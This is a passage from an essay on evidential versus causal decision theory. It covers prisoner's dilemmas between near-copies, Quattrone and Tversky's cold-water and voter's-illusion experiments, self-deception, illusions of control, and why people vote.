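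We can replace the predictor with another player. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that cooperating gives the other player $3 and defecting gives you $1. Whatever the other player does, you get $1 more by defecting, but you each get $3 if you both cooperate and only $1 if you both defect. Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with different details, because the other player's choice determines whether you get the large sum and your own choice determines only whether you get the small one.

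Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of you, who thinks so similarly that your choices match 90% of the time. Cooperating then has an evidential value of 0.9 × $3 = $2.70, and defecting has 0.1 × $3 + $1 = $1.30. In causal terms, defecting is worth exactly $1 more, whatever the probability that your near-copy cooperates. Evidentialists think it absurd for two people who reason alike to talk themselves into $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Causal theorists reply that you are choosing for only one player, and your choice won't change what your near-copy does.

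Some decision theorists accept that a mere correlation is no reason to act, but treat an exact copy as a special case. They think you should choose as though you were setting the result of the reasoning that you and your copy both carry out. Changing that shared reasoning would change both acts, just as changing the social conditions behind the white voters' votes would change all of those votes, whereas changing only your act would leave your copy's as it was. We can calculate the difference either change makes, but the first is hard to use as a guide to action when the players are only near-copies, because they have no single piece of reasoning in common and it is unclear how much similarity would be enough.

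People don't follow either theory consistently. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) describes experiments in which many participants defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. The paper interprets Newcomb's problem in a similar way and suggests that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though they could influence something even though they don't really believe they can.

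### Cold water and imaginary elections

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports two experiments that tested whether people choose actions that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. In one, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water trial. Between the two trials, they were told that a change in tolerance after exercise was a sign of how long a person would live.

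Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by political science graduate students, describes the experiment's cover story, in which people have one of two types of heart and those with the first type have more illnesses and die younger. The experimenters told half the students that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the other half that they tolerate it worse. Each group's tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was healthy. Because the two groups shifted in opposite directions, exercise alone can't explain the result. Keeping an arm in cold water can't change a person's heart type, so the students were in the same position as someone deciding whether to smoke in the lesion story.

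An evidentialist shouldn't behave like this if she knows why she is doing it. A long time in the water is a sign of a healthy heart only if it reflects how much pain the person feels. If she knows she is keeping her arm in to look healthy, her time in the water gives her no evidence that her heart is healthy. It therefore matters whether the students recognised their own motives. Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), an article on a popular psychology website, reports that 29 of the 38 denied that the information had influenced them, and that 60% of those 29 thought their heart was healthy. The article is a weak source for these figures, but Mele's *Real Self-Deception* (1998) also reports that most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance.

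Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students consciously believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, but unconsciously knew that they had. Mele, a philosopher, agrees that the students had a motive and acted on it, but sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. He compares them to a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but who believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love can motivate her even if she doesn't know, consciously or unconsciously, that it does.

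Mele's explanation is simpler, but the experiment is a problem for the tickle defence on either explanation. The defence works only if people know which inclinations are leading them to act, and most of these students did not know, or at least would not admit that they did.

A later paper, *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010), suggests a limit on this behaviour. It describes such people as intervening and then treating their own action as an observation, like someone who pushes up a barometer's needle and then reads it as a forecast. In four experiments that involved tracking dots on a screen, participants did this only when the situation was vague enough to allow it. That fits the cold-water study, since nobody can say exactly when pain becomes unbearable.

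Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment was about voting. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what decides an election. According to Wikisum, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a country where two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters were independent. One group read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

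A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories. But under the theory about party supporters, a student who decides to vote has some evidence that other supporters of Party A will vote too, and that the party will therefore win. Students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote. Quattrone and Tversky called the underlying mistake the voter's illusion.

The notes on Wikisum criticise the experiment for relying on a questionnaire about an imaginary country, because people may not behave at a real election as they say they would. The notes also report that students who read the theory about party supporters were more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. Anyone who believed this had a causal reason to vote, though a mistaken one. The experiment therefore can't show how many students knew that their vote was only a sign of what others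 would do and still voted for that reason.

### Mistaking a match for control

Quattrone and Tversky told the students what their actions were signs of. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out from experience what they control, and they often get it wrong. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe) gives the example of someone whose team happens to win when he wears certain socks, so that the socks and the win seem related. Many psychologists have attributed such illusions of control to people's inflated opinion of their own abilities.

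Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, tested another explanation, that people are good at noticing correlations and sometimes notice accidental ones. They asked 48 adults to turn one hand in an anticlockwise circle while special glasses hid it. In each of 300 trials, a dot moved on a screen for two seconds. It followed the hand in half of the trials and repeated a movement recorded in an earlier trial in the other half. Participants knew that both kinds were equally common, and after each trial they said whether they had controlled the dot.

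Participants claimed control in 88% of the trials where they had it and in 36% of those where they didn't. They were therefore wrong three times as often without control (36%) as with it (12%), and Yon and colleagues wanted to explain this illusion.

Yon and colleagues then measured how closely the dot's path matched the hand's in each trial. The closer the match, the more likely participants were to claim control, even when the match was a coincidence. Simulated participants who judged by the match alone also claimed control too readily. On a standard scale where 0 means no bias and negative numbers mean a bias towards claiming control, they scored −0.22 on average, while the real participants scored −0.71. The simulation therefore reproduces the direction of the illusion but less than a third of its size.

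A more detailed model, which treats each judgement as a gradual build-up of evidence, did better. Its predictions accounted for 66.5% of the variation in bias between participants. Adding the predictions of a version in which people also start out leaning towards "I did it" raised this only to 66.9%, which could easily be due to chance. The study shows that people can have illusions of control without an inflated view of themselves, though it doesn't rule out that such a view contributes to other illusions, such as a gambler's.

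The matches in this experiment may not have been entirely accidental. The hand and the recorded movement followed the same instruction to draw roughly one anticlockwise circle in two seconds, and their paths were usually positively correlated. To that extent the instruction was a shared cause, like the referee's coin. The participants could have distinguished this shared cause from control by doing something unexpected, such as stopping the hand or turning it the other way, and seeing whether the dot followed. The instructions did not allow this, so they had to judge control from observation alone.

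### Whether a large observed difference is a reason to vote

One vote hardly ever decides a large election, so political scientists have long wondered why people vote. Häggström and colleagues relate this puzzle to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal on a shared pasture, but together the herders ruin it. They suggest that the observed difference may explain why people vote, since in real elections it tends to stay well above zero however large the electorate. They think this difference may be connected with a voter's "satisfaction" with the process and ability to identify with the collective choice.

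This is a plausible account of satisfaction, since a large observed difference goes with a high rate of success. But, like the outsider who shared the committee's tastes, a neighbour who has the same opinions but doesn't vote is pleased with the result almost as often, so this satisfaction gives nobody a reason to vote.

The observed difference is also between voting for one candidate and voting for the other, but the puzzle is why people vote at all. To see whether a correlation could give someone a reason to vote, we have to compare voting with staying at home.

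Suppose two parties have 4 million supporters each, as in Quattrone and Tversky's imaginary country, and the independents split evenly. We know that 50.5% of the other party's supporters will vote. Turnout in Beth's party will be either 51%, and it will win, or 50%, and it will lose. She thinks these are equally likely. If Beth is a typical supporter, her own voting is slight evidence of high turnout. The probability that her party wins is 0.51/1.01, or about 50.5%, given that she votes, and 0.49/0.99, or about 49.5%, given that she doesn't.

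So if victory is worth $1,000 to Beth, then under evidential theory voting is worth about $10 more to her than staying at home, before subtracting the trouble of going to the polls. In causal terms her vote is worth practically nothing, because her party will win or lose by around 20,000 votes.

The $10 is probably too high, however. Turnout depends on things like the weather and how exciting the candidate is, and Beth already knows whether it is raining and how she feels about the candidate. Once she has taken that into account, her final decision is little evidence of what 4 million other people will do. It might still be correlated with the decisions of supporters who are weighing this same argument for voting, but there are probably not many of them. Evidentialists use this reasoning, called the tickle defence, to avoid giving bad advice about smoking, but here it removes most of the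 reason to vote that their theory seemed to provide.

If Beth had no access to the feelings she shares with other supporters, or if they really were near-copies of her, she would be back in the prisoner's dilemma on a large scale. An evidentialist would vote, while a causal theorist would say that her choice doesn't affect whether the others turn out.

A causal theorist can have good reasons to vote in other elections. If one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a close race, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, the vote has an expected value of $1,000 to the public. This is a reason to vote only for someone who cares about the public, and it no longer holds when the polls predict a landslide. A voter who tells friends that she is going may also lead some of them to vote, which is an effect of her action and not just a sign of their mood. If voting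 makes her identify more closely with the collective choice, that is also an effect of her action, even when her vote could not have changed the result.
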